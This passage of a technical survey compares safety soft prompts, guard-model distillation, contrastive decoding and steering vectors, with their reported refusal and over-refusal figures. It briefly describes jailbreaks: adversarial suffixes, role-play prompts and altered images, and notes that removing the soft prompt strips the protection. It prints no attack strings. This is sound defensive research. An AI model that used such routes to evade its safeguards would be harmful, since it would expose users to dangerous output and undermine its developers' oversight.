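Zheng, Yin and colleagues measured both numbers for eight open chat models with 7 billion parameters each in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024). They used an OpenAI model to write 100 pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the question as a failure if any answer was wrong.

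Meta's official safety prompt for Llama 2 lowered the first Mistral 7B Instruct model's compliance with the harmful questions from 65% to 20%. Llama 2 Chat complied with none of them even without a prompt, so the prompt's only effect on it was to raise refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. The count is strict, since only 112 of Llama 2's 2,000 answers to harmless questions (5.6%) were refusals.

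A safety prompt could work by helping the model recognise harm or by making refusal more likely in general. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues examined the final layer's output at the last input token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They plotted these hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Harmful and harmless questions already formed separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. It moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses. A written safety prompt therefore seems to make refusal more likely for every request, which would explain the over-refusal.

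### Directed Representation Optimization

Zheng and colleagues then trained soft prompts to move only the harmful questions towards refusal. They call the method Directed Representation Optimization, or DRO.

The first step is to run the 200 questions through the model without a safety prompt and with each of three written ones. Principal component analysis reduces every hidden state $h$ to four numbers,

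$$g(h)=V^{\top}(h-a),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the four main directions and $a$ is the centre of the data. Next, the developer fits two logistic regressions, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of their inputs. The refusal classifier,

$$f_r(h)=w_r^{\top}g(h)+b_r,$$

learns from how often the model refused each question, so a higher score means that a refusal is more likely. The harmfulness classifier $f_h$ has the same form but learns from the labels "harmful" and "harmless".

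Only then does the training of the soft prompt begin. Its vectors start as the embeddings of a written safety prompt. For each question, let $h_0$ be the hidden state after the written prompt, $h_P$ the hidden state after the soft prompt and $\Delta=f_r(h_P)-f_r(h_0)$ the change in the refusal score. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r=-l\,\ln\sigma(\Delta)-(1-l)\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

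with $l=1$ for a harmful question and $l=0$ for a harmless one. At the start the two prompts are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and every question has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If training raises a harmful question's refusal score by 2, its loss falls to 0.13. The same rise on a harmless question would increase the loss to 2.13, so there training lowers the score.

A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, does the same with the harmfulness classifier. Both depend on only four directions, and training could scramble the rest of the hidden state without raising either of them. The full objective therefore penalises changes in the remaining $n-4$ directions, which form the columns of $U$:

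$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_r+\mathcal{L}_h+\frac{0.001}{n}\,\lVert U^{\top}(h_P-h_0)\rVert^2 .$$

Unlike the likelihood and distillation losses, this objective contains no target text. The 200 questions and 160 training steps were enough.

For comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained ordinary soft prompts on the models' own answers to the same questions, making good answers more probable and bad ones less so. The table gives averages over the eight models, with the Llama 2 safety prompt as the starting point. MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to an ordinary request over an older OpenAI model's answer.

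| Prompt | Compliance, MaliciousInstruct | Compliance, AdvBench | Win rate, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.4% | 65.9% |
| Written safety prompt | 9.8% | 10.3% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 5.0% | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 63.5% |
| DRO without the penalty on other directions | 1.5% | 1.0% | 52.6% |

Most of the improvement on AdvBench comes from one model, the first Mistral Instruct, which complied with 62% of the requests under the written prompt and 6% after DRO. The other seven models complied with an average of 2.9% under the written prompt and 0.7% after DRO.

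Refusals of harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0% on average. Most of the drop came from two models with extensive safety training, Llama 2 Chat (19% to 5%) and Code Llama (22% to 7%). Zheng and colleagues generated the harmless test questions in the same way as the training questions, but took the harmful test requests from elsewhere, so the result for harmless questions is weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

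DRO can also learn incidental features of its training questions, as sentiment prefixes did with the style of film reviews. In one test, the harmful examples were all commands from AdvBench and the harmless ones were all "how to" questions. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 1.6%, but the win rate on ordinary requests fell from 63.5% to 59.0%, probably because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the format of the requests.

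### A loss on several layers

DRO uses only the last layer, and its training signal is only as good as its classifiers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, dispense with the classifiers and set their loss on many layers at once. At the last token before the answer, they compare the vector that enters a layer's feed-forward network with the safety instruction in the context, $a_1$, and without it, $a_0$. The effect of the instruction is the same as multiplying $a_0$ by a matrix, the safety operator:

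$$S=I+\frac{(a_1-a_0)\,a_0^{\top}}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2},\qquad S\,a_0=a_1 .$$

All but one of this matrix's eigenvalues are 1. The remaining one, written $s$ here, is

$$s=\frac{a_1\cdot a_0}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2},$$

and Dherin and colleagues treat it as the strength of the instruction. Their loss raises $s$ on harmful requests and pulls it back to 1 on harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-s^2\big]+\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[(1-s^2)^2\big].$$

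If $s$ is 1.1 for both kinds of request, the first part contributes −1.21 and the second contributes $0.044\rho$. A larger $\rho$ therefore gives over-refusal more weight. The main soft prompt experiment averages the loss over layers 12 to 23 of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

Nothing in this loss refers to refusal, so only experiments can establish the link between $s$ and behaviour. The measure also misses part of an instruction's effect, because it measures only changes along $a_0$. For example, an instruction that turned $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$ would leave $s$ at 1. Dherin and colleagues observe that $a_0$ and $a_1$ point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9, and argue that setting $s$ to 1 restores the model's behaviour without the instruction. But their formula still allows a change equal to 48% of the length of $a_0$ when the cosine is 0.9, so the restoration could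 be quite rough.

They used 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with 100 pairs each for training, choosing checkpoints and final testing. They also retrained DRO on the same data, with a weight $\rho$ on the part of its loss for harmless requests.

| Safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Written, one sentence | 13.8% | 19.6% |
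| Safety Operator soft prompt, $\rho=10$ | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| DRO, $\rho=0$ | 0.2% | 61.5% |
| DRO, $\rho=5$ | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| DRO, $\rho=1000$ | 25.4% | 11.9% |

Both methods can improve on the written instruction in both respects, and DRO improved on it by more. Dherin and colleagues still consider their method more reliable, because 10 of its 11 checkpoints that beat the instruction on both measures during selection also did so on the test set, compared with 88 of 137 for DRO. A developer who tests a prompt before releasing it would probably care more about the best prompt than about this proportion. But the comparison of best prompts is also flawed, because the table shows checkpoints picked for their test results and DRO had twelve times as many to pick from.

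Longer soft prompts overfitted. Dherin and colleagues trained all the vectors of an instruction of about 380 tokens. For six of the eight checkpoints they retested, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 17 to 45 percentage points higher than with the written instruction.

Even the soft prompts trained from the one-sentence instruction all increased over-refusal on XSTest, which has harmless questions that sound dangerous. Gemma refused 44% of these questions with the written instruction and a median of 53% with the 11 soft prompts. Dherin and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts make the model more sensitive to alarming words. Soft prompts don't always increase over-refusal, since the XSTest score improved when Zhang and colleagues added soft prompts for mathematics, code, science and instruction following.

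### Imitating a guard model on a phone

Some developers add a guard model, a second language model that reads each request and answer, and replaces unsafe answers with a fixed refusal. Phones have little memory to spare for a second model, so *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) trained 100 soft prompt vectors to make a small model behave as though a guard were checking it. The models tested had 1 to 3 billion parameters, with weights compressed to 4 bits each.

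Training needs requests but no labels. The model first answers a request without the soft prompt, and the guard estimates the probability $\alpha$ that this answer $y$ is safe. The combined system would return $y$ with probability $\alpha$ and the refusal $r$ with probability $1-\alpha$. If $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text when it has the soft prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\,\min\!\Big(0,\ln\frac{q(y)}{\alpha}\Big)-(1-\alpha)\,\min\!\Big(0,\ln\frac{q(r)}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

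Suppose the guard gives an answer a 0.1 chance of being safe, and the model with the soft prompt gives the refusal a probability of 0.2. The second part of the loss is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2)$, or 1.35. It falls to zero when the refusal's probability reaches 0.9, and raising the probability further brings no further reward.

This loss replaces the total variation distance, which is harder to train on. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, and it limits how much two systems can differ in behaviour. If it is 0.05, their chances of giving a safe answer differ by at most 0.05. The limit is useful only for requests on which the distance is small, and training cannot ensure that it will be small for new requests.

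On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the guard raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's share of safe answers from 71% to 99%. Adding the guard would increase computation by 114% on the smallest model and 39% on the largest. The soft prompt made Gemma 2 2B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 about 20% safer and increased computation per token by less than 10%.

The size of the safety gain depends on which model judges the answers. Alfarra and colleagues trained with one LlamaGuard model and scored the answers with a larger one from the same family. When they used a different guard, Granite Guardian, the smallest Llama model already scored 92% without the soft prompt, which left much less room for improvement. It scored 98% with the soft prompt.

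The soft prompt also reproduced the guard system's over-refusal. On 2,000 requests labelled safe, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 27% by itself, 36% with the guard and 36% with the soft prompt. With a second soft prompt, trained with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it refused 85%. This second prompt lowered the model's score for instruction following only slightly, from 58.4% to 57.0%, but lowered its score for school mathematics from 52.5% to 45.1%. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, training with the same divergence also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 20%.

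The line between a correct refusal and over-refusal can also be unclear. Alfarra and colleagues present one example as a success in which the model refuses to explain how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago, but some readers would consider that a history question.

### Subtracting the output of an opposing prompt

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, use a safety soft prompt together with an opposing one. At each token, the model runs once with each prompt, and the software combines the two sets of logits:

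$$z=z_{\text{safe}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{opposing}},\qquad \alpha=0.5 .$$

Say the safety prompt gives "Sorry" a logit of 3 and "Sure" a logit of 2, and the opposing prompt gives them 0 and 4. The combined logits are 3 and 0, so "Sorry" goes from 2.7 to 20 times as likely as "Sure".

In Focused Prefix Tuning the two weights add up to 1, which preserves whatever both prefixes agree on. Here they add up to 0.5, so if both prompts put one token 4 points ahead of another, the combined lead is only 2. Zhao and colleagues always choose the highest-scoring token, so the smaller lead doesn't affect their tests, but it would matter in a system that samples tokens at random.

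Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, 92% of the answers were harmless, compared with 71% for a written safety prompt and 84% for the same subtraction with two written prompts. The method has to process two inputs for every answer. Zhao and colleagues found little change in general helpfulness, but they used two general benchmarks, which are a poor test of how models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

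### Attacks that were not part of the training

A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safety training. Zheng and colleagues tested one that appends a string of characters found by automated search. Average compliance with harmful requests was 13.3% with the written safety prompt, 9.4% with ordinary soft prompts and 3.1% with DRO. But on Llama 2 Chat, the ordinary soft prompt raised compliance from 0% to 27%, so careless training can remove protection that a model already had. These results also somewhat overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers reused existing attack strings instead of searching for new ones against the trained prompts.

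Alfarra and colleagues tested a soft prompt against a role-playing jailbreak on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. It raised the share of safe answers from 37% to 77%. They expect that a capable attacker with full access to the model could defeat the soft prompt.

*The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that the model complies with a harmful request. Tang and colleagues noticed that models under attack often start to comply and then add a warning or a refusal late in the answer. Their method tries to get the model to refuse earlier by inserting a soft prompt of four vectors while it is writing.

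Training uses answers that the software cuts off partway. After the opening of a harmful answer, the soft prompt should make a refusal likely. After the opening of a normal answer, it should make the rest of that answer likely. A logistic regression on the final layer's hidden state learns to detect harm at the same time, giving the total loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}},$$

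where $\alpha$ is the weight on normal answers. In use, the detector checks the answer every 16 tokens. If it estimates the probability of harm at more than 0.9, the software appends the four vectors to the text so far and the model continues from there.

The table compares this with an ordinary soft prompt at the start of the input. The first two columns of results show how often attacks succeeded, and the last is a score for general ability with images.

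| Model and defence | Harmful benchmarks | Altered images | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 76.1% | 94.2% | 0.5% | 31.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary soft prompt | 3.9% | 61.8% | 3.2% | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Safety Reminder | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 31.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, none | 19.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 59.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, ordinary soft prompt | 0.2% | 53.0% | 17.4% | 31.3 |
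| Qwen2-VL, Safety Reminder | 0.7% | 7.9% | 4.6% | 55.8 |

The two defences perform similarly on the harmful benchmarks, but on altered images, which neither had trained on, the ordinary soft prompt failed more than half the time. Its position is a likely reason. A soft prompt at the start cannot adapt to what follows, and it shares attention with the image and a growing answer. The reminder comes after the harmful opening, so its keys and values depend partly on that opening, and it comes immediately before the words the model writes next.

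In a test on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, the detector's accuracy for LLaVA implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. Yet LLaVA refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests in the table. The two tests used different questions, which may partly explain the gap, but the training on normal answers probably also helps, because it teaches the model to answer normally after a false alarm. Tang and colleagues did not test attacks that search for text strings, and they acknowledge that the detector's threshold is hard to set in practice.

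### Dependence on the model and the prompt

A soft prompt protects only the model it was trained for, because its vectors are fitted to that model's weights. Zheng et al., Tang et al. and Zhao et al. all trained separate prompts for each model. A developer who updates a model would need to retest the soft prompt and perhaps retrain it. Zhao et al. list its durability under updates as an open question.

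The protection also disappears if a software fault or a user removes the soft prompt from the input, which matters most for the models that gain the most from it. Without a safety prompt, Orca 2, a Microsoft model with little safety training, complied with 70% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 1% with DRO. Llama 2 Chat complied with 1% either way.

Customers who can send only text to a hosted model cannot remove the soft prompt, but anyone running an open model can leave it out. The same kind of optimisation can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Zheng and colleagues consider safety prompts far from sufficient unless the model has had extensive safety training.

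## When a steering vector can reproduce the effect of a prompt

Unlike a prompt, a steering vector takes up no positions in the context. Software can also add it at full strength to every token, whereas a prompt's share of attention tends to shrink as a conversation grows. A developer might therefore want to replace a trained soft prompt with a steering vector that has the same effect. Whether such a vector exists depends largely on how much the prompt's effect varies from token to token.

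### One prefix vector and one steering vector

The comparison is simplest for a learned prefix of one position, which gives each head a single trained value, $\tilde v$. If the head would return $o$ without the prefix, the prefix changes its output by

$$o'-o=\lambda\tilde v-\lambda o,$$

where $\lambda$ is the prefix attention share. The term $\lambda\tilde v$ points the same way for every query, as Petrov and colleagues pointed out, but the term $-\lambda o$ shrinks the head's original output, so the direction of the total change varies.

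Suppose $\tilde v$ is $(2,2)$ and the head would return $(0.6,0.4)$. The output changes by $(0.35,0.40)$ at a position where $\lambda$ is 0.25, and by $(0.14,0.16)$ where $\lambda$ is 0.1. If $\lambda$ is 0.25 but the head would return $(1,0)$, the change is $(0.25,0.50)$. Adding one fixed vector to the head's output could match any one of these changes but not all three.

A steering vector $r$ usually enters the residual stream, from which the head computes its keys and values. Adding $r$ at every position shifts every key by $W_K r$, where $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys. For a fixed query, this changes all the scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Every value shifts by $W_V r$, so the head returns exactly $o+W_V r$. This special case appears in a proof in *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026). In a running model, $r$ also changes the head's queries, which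 can change its relative attention to the input tokens, something a prefix cannot do at its own layer.

| Control | Term added to a head's output | What varies with the query | Original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, one position | $\lambda\tilde v$ | size | shrinks |
| Prefix, several positions | $\lambda o_P$ | size and direction | shrinks |
| LLaMA-Adapter, one position | $\tanh(g)\,\tilde v$ | nothing | unchanged |
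| Steering vector at every position, query fixed | $W_V r$ | nothing | unchanged |

LLaMA-Adapter, the gated variant in the atlas of Li and colleagues, normalises attention weights over the prefix separately from those over the text, so if the prefix has only one position, its weight is always 1. The head then adds the same vector at every token, just as a steering vector applied to its output would.

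With several prefix positions, the direction of the added term can also vary, because each query mixes the trained values differently. If two prefix positions have values $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, a query that divides its prefix attention 90 to 10 gets $(1.8,0.2)$, and one that divides it 10 to 90 gets $(0.2,1.8)$. Their average, $(1,1)$, matches neither. A constant vector can replace such a prefix only if most queries divide their prefix attention in similar proportions, as Petrov and colleagues observed in some trained prefixes.

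Researchers have responded by making steering less constant. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as steering that is strong at some tokens and almost zero at others. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steers at the level of attention. Zhu and Zhu describe the interventions in this line of work as following the contributions that a prompt makes to attention.

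### Merging a prompt token into an existing token

Zhu and Zhu prove in their main theorem that, for a given query, shifting only one existing token's representation can give the same head output as adding one prompt token.

Let $t$ be the last token of the user's input. In the prompted run, a prompt token $p$ follows $t$. The steered run omits $p$ and adds $r$ to the representation of $t$. In both runs, a later token with query $q$ attends to the context. The proof makes a fixed-state assumption: $q$ and the keys and values of all other tokens are the same in both runs.

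Write $a_t$ and $a_p$ for the exponentiated scores of the two tokens and $v_t$ and $v_p$ for their values. The prompt token adds $a_p$ to the softmax denominator and $a_p v_p$ to the weighted sum of values. The steered token can supply both if its exponentiated score becomes $a_t+a_p$ and its value becomes the weighted average

$$\frac{a_t v_t+a_p v_p}{a_t+a_p}.$$

| Entry | Exponentiated score | Value |
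|---|---|---|
| Rest of the input | 3 | (1, 0) |
| Last input token | 2 | (0, 1) |
| Prompt token | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Last input token after steering | 3 | (1, 1) |

The prompted head returns $[3(1,0)+2(0,1)+1(3,1)]/6$, or $(1,0.5)$. The steered head has only two entries and returns $[3(1,0)+3(1,1)]/6$, which is also $(1,0.5)$.

It remains to find a vector $r$ that makes both changes at once. Because values are a linear function of the representation, moving $h_t$, the representation of the last input token, a third of the way towards $h_p$, that of the prompt token, gives the right value. But it gives the wrong score. The scores before exponentiation are $\ln 2=0.69$ and $\ln 1=0$, so a third of the way between them is 0.46, and the steered token needs $\ln 3=1.10$. The missing 0.64 has to come from a change that leaves the value alone. The construction therefore adds a multiple of a second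 vector, $z$:

$$r=\frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}\,(h_p-h_t)+c\,z,\qquad W_V z=0,\quad q\cdot W_K z\neq 0 .$$

The constant $c$ sets the score. The theorem's only condition on the weights and the query is that there is a direction $z$ that affects the score but not the value. This condition is mild. In gpt-oss-20b, a head's value matrix turns 2,880 numbers into 64, so at least 2,816 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and the condition fails only if none of them affects the score.

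The construction does not require $p$ to be a word, so it also applies to a single soft prompt vector. However, it ignores position encoding and the normalisation before each layer.

How realistic the fixed-state assumption is depends on the prompt's position. When a prompt follows the user's input, the input tokens cannot attend to it, so their representations are the same in both runs. A system prompt comes before the input, so the input tokens can take up information from it starting at the first layer. Zhu and Zhu note that steering the first input token would be the analogous case for a prompt at the start, but the assumption is harder to satisfy there.

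### Other queries, longer prompts and more heads

The vector $r$ depends on the query, which differs for every generated token, so Zhu and Zhu work out for which other queries the same $r$ still reproduces the prompt's effect. The steered token's value is still right if the attention weights on $p$ and $t$ are in the same ratio as before. Its score is still right if steering also multiplies the token's exponentiated score by the same factor as before. Both conditions hold when the change in the query is orthogonal to two vectors, the key difference $W_K(h_p-h_t)$ and the key shift $W_K r$.

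If each query has 64 numbers, it can change in 62 or 63 independent directions without breaking the match. Most of a random change would fall in these directions. But the remaining directions include the one that determines how strongly a token attends to the prompt, and a prompt's influence often needs to vary in this way.

In the example, suppose a later token pays more attention to the prompt, so that $a_p$ is 4 instead of 1, and everything else, including the steered token's score, stays the same. The prompted head now returns $(1.67,0.67)$, but the steered head still returns $(1,0.5)$. More attention to the steered token would not fix this, because its value is still $(1,1)$, while the weighted average of the two original tokens is now $(2,1)$.

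The error has an upper limit:

$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}}-o_{\text{prompt}}\rVert\le\frac{D}{4}\,(2\varepsilon_k+\varepsilon_r).$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the original values, $\varepsilon_k$ is how much the score difference between $p$ and $t$ changes, and $\varepsilon_r$ is how much the score added by steering changes. Both changes are at most proportional to the query's distance from the matching set, so the limit grows linearly with that distance. The error also never exceeds $D$. In the example, $D$ is 3, $\varepsilon_k$ is $\ln 4=1.39$ and $\varepsilon_r$ is zero, so the limit is 2.08, while the actual error is 0.69.

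The longer the prompt, the less reliably the match carries over from one query to another. For any single query, one vector $r$ can replace $m$ prompt tokens, even if the software has to add the same $r$ to $k$ different tokens. For the match to hold for another query, all $m+k$ tokens must keep their relative weights. Each token can rule out one direction in which the query could change, so with 64-number queries the guarantee covers at least $64-m-k$ directions. With four prompt tokens and four steered tokens, that is at least 56. A 63-token prompt could leave none, and the persona descriptions that Dong and colleagues compressed averaged about 337 tokens.

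Steering more tokens therefore may not help. Adding the same vector in more places introduces new keys whose relative weights must stay fixed, but gives the developer no new numbers to adjust. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a steering vector may still match the prompt's effect when they are not met.

A real layer also has many heads, and all of them receive the same $r$. Zhu and Zhu construct a layer with two heads in which a suitable vector exists for each head but no single vector works for both. In gpt-oss-20b, groups of eight heads share each value, and the construction would usually require a different shift for each head in the group. But the layer combines its heads' outputs before adding the result to the residual stream, so errors can cancel. In another of their examples, one head's output is too low by the same amount that the other's is too high,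 and the layer's output matches exactly.

This analysis concerns attention within one layer. The theorem holds the queries and keys of later layers fixed, but steering changes them. A developer could look for a separate vector at each layer, but Zhu and Zhu do not prove that this would make a steered model equivalent to a prompted one.

### Attention errors in OLMo 3 7B

Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose attention includes the normalisation and position encoding that the proofs leave out. They fitted a steering vector to match a four-token prompt at one query, adding it to one input token and three generated tokens. When they then changed the query artificially, the error was very small for queries in the matching set and grew with distance from that set.

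In a further test, the researchers varied the number of tokens. Errors tended to grow when they lengthened the prompt but steered only the last input token, and when they kept the prompt at one token but steered more tokens. Both trends agree with the count of excluded directions, which the researchers measured separately. The artificial changes do not show how far the queries of ordinary generated text lie from the matching set, which a developer would need to know.

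The matching vector depends on the prompt, the input and the query, so it can't be stored and reused like an ordinary steering vector. Zhu and Zhu compared it with an ordinary vector, computed as a difference of average activations. For a safety prompt, the two vectors had a positive cosine similarity at every layer tested. Zhu and Zhu call them highly correlated in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the result only as partial alignment and note that it does not show that the ordinary vector meets the conditions for a match.

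### Steering one or five tokens

A prompt acts only at the start, through cache entries that later tokens can attend to. Zhu and Zhu asked whether steering could work in a similar way. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector only to the final token of the user's prompt, or to a few tokens starting there. Despite its name, it doesn't use a learned prefix.

The experiments used OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion. Three of the five tasks called for safe answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, positive replies to negative inputs and polite replies to impolite ones. In the other two, the model had to reason through mathematics problems before giving its final answer either in a box or as plain text. A Gemini model judged whether each answer showed the required behaviour. To measure any loss of capability, the researchers tested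 accuracy on the same mathematics problems for the two formatting tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, for the other three.

One study compared a written instruction in the system prompt with steering applied to one token, five tokens or every token. For each task, it used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the strongest control while keeping at least 80% of the original capability score. The strengths ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the average length of a residual stream vector. At 10 times that length, the added vector nearly replaces the token's own content, so steering one token comes close to inserting a soft prompt vector partway through the model.

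Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering every token, and usually damaged general ability less. The selection rule may explain part of this difference, because it favours control and allows a loss of up to a fifth of the capability score. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers plotted results across steering strengths on OLMo 3 7B, where steering every token more strongly added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy.

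A stronger push at one token can partly replace a weaker push at many. If the software adds $r$ with strength $\alpha$ at a set of positions $S$, the strength needed at a single position $j$ is approximately

$$\beta=\alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the exponentiated score of position $i$ before steering. With two positions that receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the less attended one requires a strength of $4\alpha$. The formula is exact when $r$ doesn't change the attention scores. Zhu and Zhu compared a range of single-token strengths with steering of 128 positions at strength 0.1, and the predicted strength gave the smallest average error. If all 128 positions received equal attention, it would be 12.8, which is more than the largest strength in the behavioural tests. Matching the attention output is also not the same as getting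 the best behaviour, since a perfect copy of full steering would copy its side effects too.

Written instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to counteract that tendency. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned the steering layer and strength for each task but used one short instruction as the prompt. The safety instruction was two sentences telling the model to respond safely and refuse harmful requests.

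The safety test also covers only harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score lower on MMLU-Pro, the capability test. But many safety soft prompts make models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, and this probably wouldn't affect the MMLU-Pro score noticeably.

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tried reducing the steering strength gradually instead of stopping, and adjusting it according to the model's state. Several of these schedules gave stronger control than a short burst, but none was consistently better on both control and capability. Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one, but generally preserved less capability.

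The formatting results are the most surprising, because the final answer comes after the reasoning, long after steering has stopped. One explanation is that steering alters the token's keys and values in the cache, and the model attends to them when it writes the answer. Another is that steering changes the first few words and the rest follows from them. In one example, the steered model begins with "Sorry" and continues with a refusal, as any model likely would after that word. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not separate these explanations. A further experiment could restore the original cache entries after the first sentence and test whether the behaviour continues.

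### What response tokens take from a soft prompt

Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on their 256-vector mathematics soft prompt for gpt-oss-20b by controlling which tokens could attend to it. A soft prompt can affect an answer directly, when the answer's tokens attend to it, or indirectly, when those tokens attend to question tokens that have attended to it.

To separate the routes, the researchers ran each model on the same 60 answers, cut off after 4,096 tokens, and compared its next-token probabilities with the teacher's. The soft prompt reduced the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.213 to 0.032. The table shows how much of that improvement remained under each restriction.

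| Tokens that can attend to the soft prompt | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| Answer tokens only | 80% |
| Question tokens only | 33% |
| None | about 1% |
| Answer tokens only, each given the same average at layer 5 | 28% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from answer tokens attending to the soft prompt as the model writes. The shares for the two routes add up to more than 100%, so the routes partly duplicate each other.

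The last row is the most relevant to steering vectors. At layer 5, Zhang and colleagues averaged the soft prompt's contribution across all the answer tokens and gave each token that average. This removed only the differences between tokens, as replacing the contribution at that layer with a constant vector would. The improvement fell from 80% to 28%, even though the averaging applied to only one of the model's 24 layers.

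This is probably because the soft prompt mainly makes the model check its work, which is useful at the end of a calculation step but not in the middle of an equation. A constant push towards checking would be too strong at most tokens and too weak at the few where checking helps.

The experiment tested only the average vector, and a constant vector trained for the purpose might do better. Averaging also removed variation in both how much the soft prompt contributes to each token and the direction of that contribution. If the amount matters most, a steering vector with a different strength at each token could recover much of the loss, but it could not if the direction matters. Averaging only the direction, while keeping the amount for each token, would help to show which matters more.

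These figures come from a single soft prompt, have no confidence intervals, and measure agreement with the teacher's predictions rather than correct answers. Zhang and colleagues call the finer comparisons tentative. The prompt is also for mathematics, and a persona may need less variation, since Dong and colleagues kept most of the effect of a full persona description with single vectors. The amount such a vector adds could still vary from token to token, so a steering vector of constant size might not do as well.

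## How prompts and steering vectors compare in tests

The analysis of attention shows when a steering vector can copy a prompt's effect, but developers mostly want to know which control works better. Several groups have compared the two since 2025, nearly always using text prompts. Their results may not hold for soft prompts, because gradient descent tunes a soft prompt to its target, while a text prompt depends on how well it is worded.

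### Rankings on AxBench

Much of the evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark that a group led by Zhengxuan Wu released in 2025. The model has to answer ordinary questions while working in an assigned concept, such as terms related to apple trees. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the question ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

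$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f}.$$

An answer that scores 1 for the concept and 2 for everything else gets 1.5 overall, but a 0 for anything makes the overall score 0. A vector that makes the model mention apple trees in gibberish therefore scores 0. The text prompts in this test are instructions of about 100 tokens, placed before the question, that ask for the concept.

Text prompts clearly beat steering vectors in the first results. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected the training objective, which only made answers containing the concept more likely. Their alternative, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same question $x$: one with the concept, $y^c$, and one without it, $y$. While the software adds the vector $v$ at a randomly chosen strength, the answer with the concept should win:

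$$\Delta^+=\frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\ln p_v(y^c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\ln p_v(y\mid x).$$

The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and rises when the unmodified model assigns the concept answer a low probability. A matching term, $\Delta^-$, covers the opposite case, where the vector's direction is removed from the residual stream and the plain answer should score higher than the concept answer. Training minimises $-\ln\sigma(\Delta^+)-\ln\sigma(\Delta^-)$, so that one vector can both introduce a concept and suppress it.

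Two methods from May 2026 developed steering further. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained vector to only four tokens of the user's prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* steers at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. The table combines the scores from both papers, including figures from Wu's earlier work. AxBench has a separate set of concepts for each model and layer.

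| Control | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | – |
| RePS vector, every token | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 0.80 | – | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Constant vectors at every layer | – | 0.78 | 1.05 | – |
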